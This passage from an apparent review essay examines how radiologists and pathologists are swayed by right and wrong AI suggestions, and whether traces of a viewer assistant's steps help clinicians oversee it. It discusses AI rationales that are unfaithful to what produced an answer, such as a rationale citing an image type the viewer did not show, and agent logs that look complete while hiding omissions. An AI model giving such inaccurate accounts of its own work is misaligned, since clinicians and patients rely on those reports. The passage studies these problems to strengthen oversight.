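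The junior residents had some doubts about the wrong estimates, giving them a median confidence of 3 out of 5, compared with 4 for the reasonable ones. The senior residents' confidence fell further, from 5 to 1. Many junior residents probably had no firm answer of their own to replace an estimate they doubted, since even with reasonable estimates they put only 57.3% of cases in the right BI-RADS group.

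This experiment also had no condition without AI, and about half of the estimates were wrong. The senior residents resisted wrong advice better than the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment, perhaps because they worked from text instead of images. When a report already describes a mass as irregular, the reader only needs to know what that implies. A reader looking at an image must first recognize that the mass is irregular, and a wrong suggestion can interfere with that recognition.

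### Why residents changed their minds

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026) came closer to ordinary practice by using a commercial program and planting no errors. Ten residents with 3 to 12 months of experience in breast imaging assessed 223 breasts without AI. Four weeks later they reassessed them with access to the AI's marks, the level of suspicion it assigned and their own earlier answers.

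The residents changed the BI-RADS category in 216 of 2,230 readings (9.7%). Of these changes, 131 moved the category closer to the reference category two experts had agreed on for that breast, 80 moved it further away and 5 did neither.

Residents had to give a reason for each change. In 79 cases, the AI had highlighted something they had overlooked, and in 70 they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. The remaining 67 changes had other or unclear reasons. A resident who changes her answer only because the AI disagrees has no new evidence beyond that disagreement, unlike one who looks again at a marked spot and sees a mass in the image.

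Trust played a larger part when residents kept the category and changed only their confidence. They gave it as the reason for 271 of 325 such changes. Most changes in confidence were increases, and ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 rose from 70.0% to 81.3% of readings, while exact agreement with the experts rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%. Some of the added confidence may have come from seeing the images a second time, which can't be ruled out because nobody did a second reading without AI.

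The residents improved more on breasts that the experts had rated as suspicious (category 4 or 5). They chose one of those categories in 82.3% of these readings with AI, up from 72.0% without it.

When the AI found nothing, the residents lowered the category 67 times and raised it 12 times. The AI had analysed only the two-dimensional mammograms, but the residents also had tomosynthesis, which shows the breast as a series of thin slices. A resident could have seen something real on those slices and then dismissed it because the AI reported nothing. The published figures don't show whether this happened. An assistant that samples every tenth slice of a CT could mislead a radiologist in the same way.

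The residents' 46.6% agreement without AI also gives a rough baseline for the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. If the inexperienced radiologists in that experiment would have been right about as often without AI, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by 33 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by 27. These numbers are only an illustration, because the readers and images differed between the two studies.

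### Ten seconds per image

Pathologists often estimate by eye what share of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. Some genetic tests are unreliable below a minimum share (25% for one common method). Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 pathologists, residents and other pathology staff to make such estimates for 20 images. The participants did this unaided, then again two weeks later with estimates from a working AI model. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

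The AI reduced the mean error of the estimates from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But the decision to run a genetic test depends on whether the estimate is above or below 25%. Participants followed the AI from the right side of that threshold to the wrong one slightly more often (38 of 560 readings) than from the wrong side to the right one (29 readings).

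Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of about 7%, which is the 38 harmful reversals as a share of all readings. This is close to the 6 to 11% they cite from other medical fields. But the total includes readings in which the AI was right, where this kind of error could not occur. If the AI's estimate had been on the wrong side of the 25% threshold for five of the 20 images, participants would have received wrong advice in 140 readings and switched to the wrong side in 27% of them.

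Some reversals may also have had nothing to do with the AI. The same person might estimate 24% one day and 27% two weeks later, and the experiment had no second round without AI to measure this variation.

Harmful reversals were no more frequent with the countdown (19) than without it (19). Their average distance from the truth was 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but with so few cases this difference could be due to chance. A countdown is also an imperfect imitation of clinical work, where the pressure comes from the number of cases still waiting.

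Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, analysed the same experiment for anchoring, the tendency of a number to pull later estimates towards it. If $I$ is the reader's first estimate, $A$ the AI's estimate and $F$ the reader's final one, her reliance on the AI is

$$R = \frac{|F-I|}{|F-A|+|F-I|}$$

$R$ is 0 if a participant ignores the AI and 1 if she adopts its estimate. It averaged 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it. In a statistical model, the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence on the final answer as the participant's own first estimate.

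Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI suggests 40%, and she settles on 30%, so that $R$ is 0.5. If the true share is 20%, her revised estimate is now on the wrong side of the 25% threshold. If the true share is 40%, her revised estimate is on the correct side but still 10 points too low. $R$ is the same in both cases, even though she trusted the AI too much in the first and too little in the second.

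### Correct advice that readers ignore

Rejecting good advice can also harm patients. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

In the pathology experiment, participants crossed the 25% threshold to agree with the AI in only 67 of 560 readings. Rosbach and colleagues describe them as largely unwilling to adopt advice, correct or not, that contradicted their first judgement. This is compatible with the strong anchoring, because a reader can move halfway towards the AI's number and stay on the same side of 25%.

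Sánchez describes a larger gap between a model's score and that of the doctors who used it. In a randomised trial, 50 doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have dismissed its correct suggestions or asked it poor questions, but the trial did not measure which. It also used only six cases.

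General scepticism would therefore be a poor remedy, because a reader who gives every suggestion less weight will avoid some errors but also miss some corrections. Readers benefit from being able to judge each suggestion individually. The senior residents could apparently do this with written findings, since they had full confidence in reasonable estimates and almost none in wrong ones.

### Does experience protect readers?

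In the experiments that isolated wrong advice, experienced readers usually resisted it better. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on brain MR scans. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm where there was none. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

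Pathology studies have reached similar conclusions. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* concludes that young pathologists are the most vulnerable. In the 2026 analysis by Rosbach and colleagues, participants relied less on the AI if they had more experience or were more confident in their unaided estimates.

A much larger study, *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024), found that experience did not predict who benefits from AI. It analysed data from 140 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI and gave a probability from 0 to 100 for each of 15 possible findings, such as fluid in the lungs. The researchers measured how much the AI reduced each radiologist's average error, using reference probabilities for comparison.

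Without AI, the average error ranged from about 6 to 14 points, depending on the radiologist. The AI's effect on error also varied between radiologists, and an average over all of them would have hidden most of this variation. The effect ranged from an increase of 1.3 points to a reduction of 1.4. For judging whether the X-ray was abnormal at all, it ranged from an increase of 8.9 points to a reduction of 5.6. Error fell by an average of 0.47 points among the half of radiologists who benefited most from the AI, and rose by an average of 0.36 among the other half.

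Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict which radiologists would benefit from the AI. The AI's errors mattered more, because inaccurate predictions worsened the radiologists' performance overall and on half of the individual findings.

These results may be compatible with those of the smaller experiments. Yu and colleagues mainly measured the combined effect of right and wrong predictions, whereas the others looked separately at wrong ones. If senior radiologists give all advice less weight, wrong advice would hurt them less and right advice would help them less, and these differences could cancel out in the combined measure. A few readers could also skew the results of the smaller experiments. The very experienced group in the mammogram experiment had only five radiologists, so one unusually trusting reader could have changed its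 average noticeably.

Weaker radiologists did not reliably benefit more from AI either. Yu and colleagues measured unaided skill on one set of cases and the effect of the AI on another. When they used the same cases for both, weaker radiologists appeared to benefit more, but this was a statistical artefact. Someone who happens to do badly on a set of cases will tend to do better the next time, with or without help. The same artefact may explain some of the weakest reader's large gain in the British lung screening trial described earlier.

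Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by wrong suggestions. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received suggestions with planted errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. The trial did not include an untrained group, which might have done worse. In another experiment Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert, so part of the problem may be how doctors take advice from any source.

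### A wrong category and a wrong slice

Elnaeem notes that the controlled experiments on wrong suggestions come from mammography, chest X-rays and pathology, and that none tested sonographers during live scanning. The aneurysm study extends this evidence to a volumetric scan, but no experiment has tested readers with planted errors in a viewer assistant's output. How well the results apply to such an assistant depends on what it provides.

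They apply most directly to measurements. A lung tumour up to 30 mm across falls into a lower size category than a larger one. Suppose the radiologist measures the former smoker's tumour at 29 mm, the assistant reports 33 mm, and she settles on 31 mm. She has moved only halfway to the assistant's figure, but the tumour is now in the higher category. Combining two independent measurements can be sensible, but it would be a mistake if the assistant had guessed the tumour's edges from a rough box, as an assistant did in the MRI case described earlier.

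A statement such as "no lymph nodes involved" is similar to a suggested BI-RADS category because the reader can check either conclusion against the images. A selection of slices is not a conclusion of this kind. This contrast is an argument that nobody has tested.

When a program suggests a wrong category, the image that contradicts it is usually still on the screen, but that image may be missing when the program chooses the wrong slices. Suppose the assistant shows the lymph node beside the former smoker's windpipe and calls it benign. The radiologist can measure the node, check its uptake on PET and disagree. If the assistant shows only slices through the tumour, she has no claim about the node to dispute and must suspect that something is missing before she can look for it.

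If this is right, experiments with wrong categories will understate how often readers accept an incomplete selection. In the earlier formula, a wrong category mainly lowers $r$, the reader's chance of reporting a lesion she is shown. When the selection is missing a slice, she has to find the lesion through her own search.

The argument is weaker for slices that are plainly wrong, because the radiologist can see that they show no tumour. A slice shown without a diagnosis may also influence her less than a suggested category would, so selecting slices could be safer than suggesting categories for lesions that the assistant does show.

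The closest evidence comes from the breast-screening test by Taib and colleagues, in which readers missed more of the unmarked cancers even though they could see the whole mammogram.

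## Does a record of the assistant's steps help clinicians check its work?

A radiologist can use a trace to catch an omission, such as a lymph node the assistant never visited. But this works only if the trace is complete and reflects what produced the assistant's answer, and if she has time to read it.

### What a trace makes possible

*MEDOPENCLAW and MEDFLOW-BENCH* says that MedOpenClaw's trace lets someone later reconstruct which views the model opened, which programs it ran and what evidence it had when it answered. A hospital investigating a missed cancer could step through the session a year later and see the same images the model saw.

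Running the assistant again cannot replace a record of its steps, because the same inputs can produce different results. The developers had a model outline the tumour in one brain MRI case ten times with identical inputs. Some outlines covered large areas of brain outside the tumour, and others looked roughly right. Some runs stopped after marking a starting point, and two returned no outline. A hospital that stored only the instructions and the model's name could not find out afterwards what the radiologist had seen.

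A trace also links an answer to a slice and a point in the scan, so the radiologist can quickly check any finding the assistant reports.

Traces can also expose faults that are not apparent from a plausible answer, such as the fusion display that showed the wrong type of MRI, or the correct tumour outline that a model discarded. But the developers had the reference answers, so they already knew which cases were wrong and read those traces looking for an error. A clinician does not know in advance whether a trace contains an error, and most traces from a good assistant will not.

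Keeping a record of viewer steps can reduce accuracy. GPT-5.5 got better evidence scores on brain MRI and lung PET/CT from one large picture of tiled slices than from operating the viewer, but the tiled method leaves no such record. With some models, a hospital may have to choose between the method that performs better and the one its staff can check.

### Slices that the assistant skipped

Suppose an assistant looks at every tenth slice of a chest CT with 1 mm slices, and a nodule spans six slices. The sampling can start at any of ten positions relative to the nodule, and six of them put a sampled slice through it. The chance that the assistant sees any part of the nodule is therefore 60%. In general, for a nodule that spans $n$ slices and an assistant that looks at every $k$-th slice, the chance is

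$$P = \min\left(1, \frac{n}{k}\right)$$

Even 60% is a generous estimate, because a slice near the edge of a nodule shows only a small part of it. In a spherical nodule 6 mm across, the visible spot is just over 3 mm wide in the two outermost slices and at least 5 mm wide in the middle four. If the model can detect only spots at least 5 mm wide, only the middle four slices count, and the chance falls to 40%.

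Suppose a radiologist checks the assistant by replaying its trace. In the 40% of cases where the sampling stepped over the whole nodule, none of the 30 replayed images contains it. The log would be accurate, and she could read every image correctly and still report a clear lung. Among 100 patients with one such nodule each, this check would miss at least 40, however long she spent on it.

The log contains the sampling setting, but she would have to notice it and work out what it implies. A display could show that the assistant saw 30 of 300 slices, and that a lesion up to 9 mm long could lie unseen between two of the 30. It could also colour the skipped slices on the scroll bar so she could go straight to them.

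The assistant could close some of the gap by making a second pass that started five slices later. Together, the two passes would cover every fifth slice, so no six-slice nodule could fall between the samples. This would require only 30 more images. A 4 mm nodule could still fall between the samples one time in five.

Coverage also depends on the window. The former smoker's trace shows the chest only in the lung window, in which nobody could have judged the lymph nodes, yet a single coverage figure would count those slices as seen. The display would need a separate figure for each window and each series.

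### How people supervise an agent through its log

The closest experiments on reading records of an AI's steps come from web browsing and programming, where agents (AI programs that carry out several steps on their own) already keep similar logs. None of the participants was reading a scan, so their error rates don't transfer to radiology, though the kinds of mistakes they made are more likely to.

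In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of people checking an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants. The agent's log listed its plan, each action and summaries of groups of actions, with screenshots that participants could open from the text.

In the first study, participants supervised several tasks at once. Excluding runs that hit technical errors or timed out, the person and the agent together failed one of nine pizza orders and ten of twelve attempts to calculate the savings from an annual aquarium pass. According to the log of the failed pizza order, the agent had added three items to the cart. The participant read and believed this, but the browser showed only two.

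Another task was to find all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site. In most of the failed attempts, the agent had not scrolled down to the appetizer section, although its heading was visible on the screen. The participants could have spotted this in the screenshots, and needed no medical training to do so. An assistant that never scrolls to the lymph nodes makes the same kind of omission.

The second study compared three shorter ways of presenting a finished log. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often justified it by saying that the agent had followed a reasonable process. Clinicians reading a viewer trace could justify a wrong answer in the same way. An assistant that opens the CT, sets the lung window, scrolls, goes to the tumour and overlays the PET has followed the steps a competent radiologist would, so someone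 who reads only the list of steps will find nothing to object to.

In the third study, the researchers built a new display showing what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Participants found errors faster with it (Hedges' g of −0.65, a drop in average time of about two-thirds of a standard deviation), but their accuracy barely changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent's answer than with the old display (0.85). With 12 participants, these figures are all uncertain, but the combination is worrying for medicine because a radiologist who is more confident in a wrong answer is less likely to ask a colleague.

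Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that listing and summarising an agent's steps creates "an illusion of accountability". That is a strong conclusion to draw from three small studies of web tasks, but it fits the arithmetic above, in which a complete replay does not protect against a skipped nodule.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested more directly how people respond to faults that don't show on the screen. They had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes had a silent defect that the checks missed. Participants readily recognised the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident.

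Some of them ran general checks that could not have revealed the defect, and some produced evidence of the defect but misread it. A radiologist who replays 30 correct images would likewise be running a check that cannot find the missing nodule. Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who described checking less after a run of good results. One had examined the AI's work at first, then decided to leave the work to the AI once it seemed to be doing a good job.

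Both papers describe people doing assigned tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, points out that most research on overseeing AI is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks, and that studies of everyday use are only beginning. A radiologist should be more careful than a volunteer ordering a pizza because she has more at stake, but the other cases on her worklist may leave her less time to check.

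### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Sánchez names explainable AI and mandatory human oversight as the most commonly proposed safeguards for diagnostic AI. A trace, which lists the assistant's steps, is meant to support both. Research on explanations is therefore relevant to traces, although explanations usually give reasons for an answer rather than list steps.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) treats checking an AI's answer as a choice in which people weigh effort against benefit. They can accept the answer, do the task alone, or use the explanation to check the answer. If reading the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, it gives them no new reason to check. If the task is hard and the explanation makes checking easy, they should check more and over-rely less.

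Researchers used mazes with four possible exits to test whether explanations reduce over-reliance on AI. The AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze, and others got the route in words ("left, up, right"), which takes more work to follow. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall. The mazes ranged from 10 by 10 to 50 by 50 squares. The researchers predicted that highlighting would make little difference in the small mazes, which are easy to solve unaided, and a larger difference in the bigger ones. They concluded that explanations can reduce over-reliance, which is more hopeful than much of the earlier research.

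In the maze task, a highlighted route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves the answer, so the participant can ignore the rest of the maze. A key slice does nearly the same for "there is a tumour in the right upper lobe", but no key slice can do this for "no lymph nodes involved". Checking that statement takes about as much effort as doing the search, so on the account by Vasconcelos and colleagues, showing key slices should do little to reduce over-reliance.

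A real assistant can also attach a convincing image slice to a wrong conclusion. The maze experiments avoided this problem because the researchers wrote the explanations themselves and made sure that each wrong answer came with a visibly wrong route.

With medical images, the results are mixed. In a randomised experiment, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, read chest X-rays with simulated AI advice. The advice came with either a box around the suspicious region or a typical example of the suggested diagnosis for comparison. When the advice was correct, physicians gave the right diagnosis in 92.8% of readings with boxes and 85.3% with examples. When the advice was wrong, they gave the right diagnosis in only 23.6% of readings with boxes and 26.1% with examples, a difference that could be due to chance.

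The boxes also led physicians to agree with the AI faster, whether it was right or wrong. Every participant received some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether a box does more harm than an answer with no explanation. The physicians had looked at the X-ray before they saw the advice, and it was available throughout. The results therefore suggest that pointing at the relevant part of an image isn't enough to make people catch a wrong diagnosis.

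*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result. The study gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. One group had no AI. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or its step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. Accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher with the step-by-step argument than without AI. The gains with the plain diagnosis (5.0 points) and the list (2.5 points) could be due to chance.

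Spitzer and colleagues think the step-by-step argument helped radiologists recognise the model's mistakes. Their figures support this when the argument is compared with the list, but not with the plain diagnosis.

| Form of the AI's output | Accuracy of the AI alone | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 75% | 25.0 to 30.6% |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 63.3 to 80.0% |
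| Step-by-step argument | 80% | 30.4% |

(The ranges cover cases where the explanation was itself correct and cases where it was not.)

Radiologists who read the argument followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who got hardly any explanation. Part of their advantage probably came from better advice, since the model was right more often when it wrote out its steps. The advantage over the plain diagnosis remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the AI's answers were correct. It was not significant when they kept only the cases in which all three versions were equally right or equally wrong. But that restriction also removed the cases where the format could have made the most difference, so it is still unclear whether the format itself helped.

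When the model's diagnosis was correct but its step-by-step argument contained an error, radiologists followed the diagnosis in 94.0% of readings, compared with 90.8% when the argument was correct. They may have spotted the error and agreed with the diagnosis on their own grounds, or they may not have read closely. Either way, the quality of the written reasoning had little influence on whether they followed the diagnosis, and radiologists are unlikely to read a technical log more closely.

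### What the model used and what it says it used

An assistant's work can leave two records. The viewer's log lists what the model opened, and the written rationale is the model's explanation of its answer. Neither shows which images the answer depended on. Researchers call a record faithful if it matches what produced the output, which a record can fail to do even when every detail in it is accurate.

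The viewer's log is the more trustworthy of the two because the model doesn't write it. The log shows that a slice was available to the model, but not whether the slice affected its answer. A MedOpenClaw experiment that limited Gemini's viewer actions gives reason to doubt that it did. On lung PET/CT, Gemini named the correct lobe in 57% of cases both when it could take one action and when it could take fifteen, although it was much better at finding the tumour with fifteen.

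On average, the extra steps in the longer logs did not improve the model's answer about the lobe. A radiologist could not tell this from reading one of those logs, and would naturally assume that the model had scrolled through the chest, found the tumour and then named the lobe.

The written rationale is even weaker evidence. The model writes it at the end, and nothing ensures that it matches the log. In the brain MRI case described earlier, the rationale cited one type of image while the viewer displayed another. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge, citing other research, that a language model's explanations can be unfaithful to its decision, and that such explanations do little to help verify its reasoning. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues raise the same concern about agents' explanations.

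A developer can test whether an assistant's answer depends on the evidence it cites by changing that evidence. Suppose an assistant cites the slice at −84 mm as its reason for reporting a tumour in the right upper lobe. The developer blanks out the tumour on all the images and runs the case again. If the assistant still reports a tumour there, its answer did not depend on the evidence it cited. Repeated runs of the same case differ even when the images are unchanged, so the developer would need several runs with the tumour and several without. This testing is feasible before a hospital buys the software, but not for each patient.

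Faithfulness matters more for some claims than for others. If the cited slice plainly shows a tumour in the right upper lobe, the radiologist can accept the location even if the model guessed it. She has no such image for "no lymph nodes involved", so she has to trust that the assistant looked for nodes and based its answer on what it saw. Neither the log nor the rationale can assure her of the latter.

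### The time it takes to read a trace

Reading the trace also has to take less time than the assistant saves. In the British lung screening trial, radiologists who started from a radiographer's list of nodules saved 1.9 minutes (114 seconds) per scan. If a viewer assistant saved as much and used all 20 of its permitted rounds, spending 5.7 seconds reading each round would use up the whole saving. Some rounds take longer than that to check, because a single scroll can return 30 images.

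Participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found the log wordy and repetitive, and one said it was hard to return to a run they hadn't checked immediately. Summaries are quicker to read, but they can hide important details, as "scroll, 300 slices" does. A full log is therefore probably better suited to an investigation after something has gone wrong, when someone has time to read it. For daily reading, radiologists need a short display that software generates from the log to highlight what the assistant did not do.

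### What a checkable trace would show

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues recommend that displays show the steps an agent took, along with sources it did not investigate, information it searched for but did not find, and decisions that had a large effect on the result. The table shows how this would apply to an image viewer, with examples from the earlier cases. No experiment has tested such a display with radiologists.

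| Item | What the display would show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The share of slices shown in each series and window, and the longest unseen stretch | Former smoker: 10% of the chest in the lung window, gaps of 9 mm, no pass in the soft-tissue window |
| Unopened series | Every series that the assistant never had on the screen | Former smoker: the older CT |
| Alignment quality | The distance between matching borders on the two scans, for more than one organ | Hot spot near the diaphragm: liver border 10 mm higher on PET than on CT |
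| Settings | The sampling step, window and transform behind each saved image | Brain MRI: both newer images attached to the same transform |
| Discarded candidates | Every location that the assistant marked and then dropped | Lung PET/CT: the first outline, in the correct lobe |

MedOpenClaw's log already contains most of the information needed for these items. It records each change of series and each scroll with its step, and the viewer can report the full range of slices. A display has to count what appeared on the screen, because the test system loads every series before the model starts and counting loaded files would show them all as opened.

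A log entry showing that a registration program ran without error doesn't show how well the images align, so alignment needs to be measured separately. The display should give the misalignment distance for each organ, since a single average could hide a mismatch at the diaphragm, and show the coronal view beside these distances.

Discarded candidates may be the easiest item to add to the record. In the lung case, the assistant produced two outlines for the same label in different lungs, and a simple rule could have flagged the conflict. The radiologist would then have looked at both places and had a good chance of finding the tumour. A long list of discarded candidates would make checking harder, so the display might show only those that an outlining program had marked as a lesion.

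For a negative finding such as "no lymph nodes involved", the display could instead list the regions where the assistant looked for nodes, with the window and the number of slices for each. For the former smoker, the list would be empty, showing that no evidence supported the claim. The results of Dissanayake and colleagues suggest presenting this visibly as a failed check, since their participants reacted to visible failures and overlooked silent ones. But if an assistant samples every scan sparsely, the warning will appear on every scan, and readers will learn to dismiss it.

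A high coverage figure could also mislead, by giving false reassurance. It shows that the viewer sent the slices to the model, but the model can still miss what is on them. In the tests by Maksudov and colleagues, models outlined lung nodules poorly even when the instructions specified which slice to open. A radiologist who sees "300 of 300 slices" may feel she can skip her own search, even though the figure rules out only one reason for a missed nodule, which is that the model never received the slice.

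## Do clinicians lose unaided skill after working with automation?

Most safeguards against a viewer assistant's mistakes depend on a reader who can still search a scan without help. If the assistant does most of the searching, the reader may get worse at it, and those safeguards would weaken even if the rules stayed the same. There are no direct measurements of this effect for viewer steps. The closest evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the large bowel and looks for growths on a screen.

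A doctor performing a colonoscopy, like a radiologist reading a CT, has to bring every part of the organ into view and then notice what is there. Detection software helps only with noticing, by drawing a box around suspected growths on the live video. A viewer assistant that picks CT slices also takes over part of bringing the organ into view.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared how well doctors at four Polish centres performed colonoscopies without AI before and after the centres installed it. The centres installed the software between 25 November and 14 December 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the examination date determined whether the software was on, so the same doctors did some colonoscopies with it and some without.

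The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. Adenomas are growths that can turn into cancer, and higher detection rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

| Period | Software | Colonoscopies | At least one adenoma or cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI | Not installed | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
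| Three months after AI | Off | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| Three months after AI | On | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

The unaided adenoma detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). When the researchers adjusted for the patients' age, sex and reason for referral, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after AI was introduced. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after installation to give doctors time to get used to the software. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

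The fall in detection didn't show up in the most dangerous findings. Doctors found 0.062 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy before AI and 0.063 after, and cancers in 6 of 795 patients before and 8 of 648 after. There were too few of these findings to rule out a loss, but the additional adenomas doctors missed were probably mostly early ones.

The fall was also uneven across centres and doctors. The rate at the centre that started highest fell from 39.7% to 27.6%, while the rate at another fell from 21.7% to 20.9%. Without the highest centre, the published counts give a fall from 24.7% to 20.2%, which could be due to chance. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. Perhaps the better performers had more skill to lose. Budzyń and colleagues also raise the possibility of regression to the mean, in which a centre that had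 an unusually good autumn by chance would have fallen back anyway.

### Lost skill, less effort or different patients?

Deskilling results from lack of practice, but these doctors still did 648 of the counted colonoscopies without AI in the second period, only 18% fewer than in the first. It would be surprising if that reduction made people with decades of experience lose a fifth of their detection rate in three months.

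Budzyń and colleagues suggest a different mechanism, assuming that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when it is off. This is a change in effort rather than ability. It would harm patients just as much while it lasted, but a doctor who noticed it could presumably reverse it much faster than relearn a skill.

The study can't confirm that explanation either, because other things changed that winter. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed capacity, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Doctors may have hurried, and the extra patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Withdrawal times, or how long a doctor inspects the bowel while pulling the camera back, would have helped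 to show whether doctors hurried, but the researchers didn't have them.

The patients differed between the periods. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, which should lower the detection rate, and the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should raise it. The researchers could adjust for age and sex, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had been referred. The study also had no comparison centre that worked without AI over the same months.

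The detection rate with the software on was 25.3%, no higher than the unaided rate before AI, which suggests that something besides unaided skill had changed. In a randomised trial, the same software had raised detection by about a fifth. A similar gain would have brought the rate to about 34% if the doctors and patients had stayed the same. Different patients or a heavier workload could explain the shortfall. Doctors may also have viewed less of the bowel with the camera, and the software can't mark a growth that never appears on the screen.

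Among patients in whom doctors found any adenomas, the average number per patient was 1.91 before AI and 1.92 after. If doctors had started overlooking more adenomas, they should have found fewer in these patients too. The steady average fits better with fewer patients having adenomas than with a loss of skill, although the figures are too uncertain to rule out a real drop.

### Published criticisms and the authors' reply

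Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers differences between the two groups of patients a major concern and doubts that the adjustments corrected for them. She also finds it unclear whether the trial had randomised all the patients examined without AI in the second period. The overall unaided rate of 25.7% was below the US target of 35%, so the result may not apply to American doctors. In *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills among* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

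Some doctors object more to the word "deskilling" than to the data. In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe "skill reallocation". A doctor who can count on the software to spot polyps may focus less on watching every frame and more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel or judging which growths matter. The Polish results show no sign of benefit from such a shift, since detection with the software on didn't exceed the earlier unaided rate, but the study didn't measure how much of the bowel the doctors exposed.

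In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov suggest that the study may have underestimated the problem because its detection rate left out sessile serrated lesions, which are flat growths. They also cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when they used AI, and conclude that doctors may look for the software's marks rather than for polyps. That experiment concerns how doctors look while using AI, so it can only suggest how a habit might form.

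In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues agree that the loss could be larger for flat growths, because finding them takes more mental effort. They describe their study as a way to generate hypotheses and call for trials to test whether the effect is real.

Their result also raises a question about the trials that made detection software look so useful. Those trials compared colonoscopies with and without the software. If exposure to AI worsens doctors' unaided work, it could have lowered the unaided group's results and made the software look more useful than it was. In the Polish figures, AI appears to add 2.9 percentage points compared with unaided colonoscopies from the same months, but to lose 3.1 compared with those from before AI was introduced. Zhou thinks this suspicion about the trials is difficult to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's unaided group had used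 AI.

### Follow-up in Norway and Japan

Sánchez's review counts the Polish study as the only direct evidence on unaided skill after exposure to AI, but at least two other groups have measured it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without detection software, then with it, then without it again, and aimed for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. The researchers measured how often the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

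| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (over 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The experienced doctors' polyp detection rates barely changed. The inexperienced doctors improved with the software, and part of the gain seems to persist after its removal. But their later patients were more likely to have polyps, because they were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. Once the researchers adjusted for such differences, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as at the start (odds ratio 1.03).

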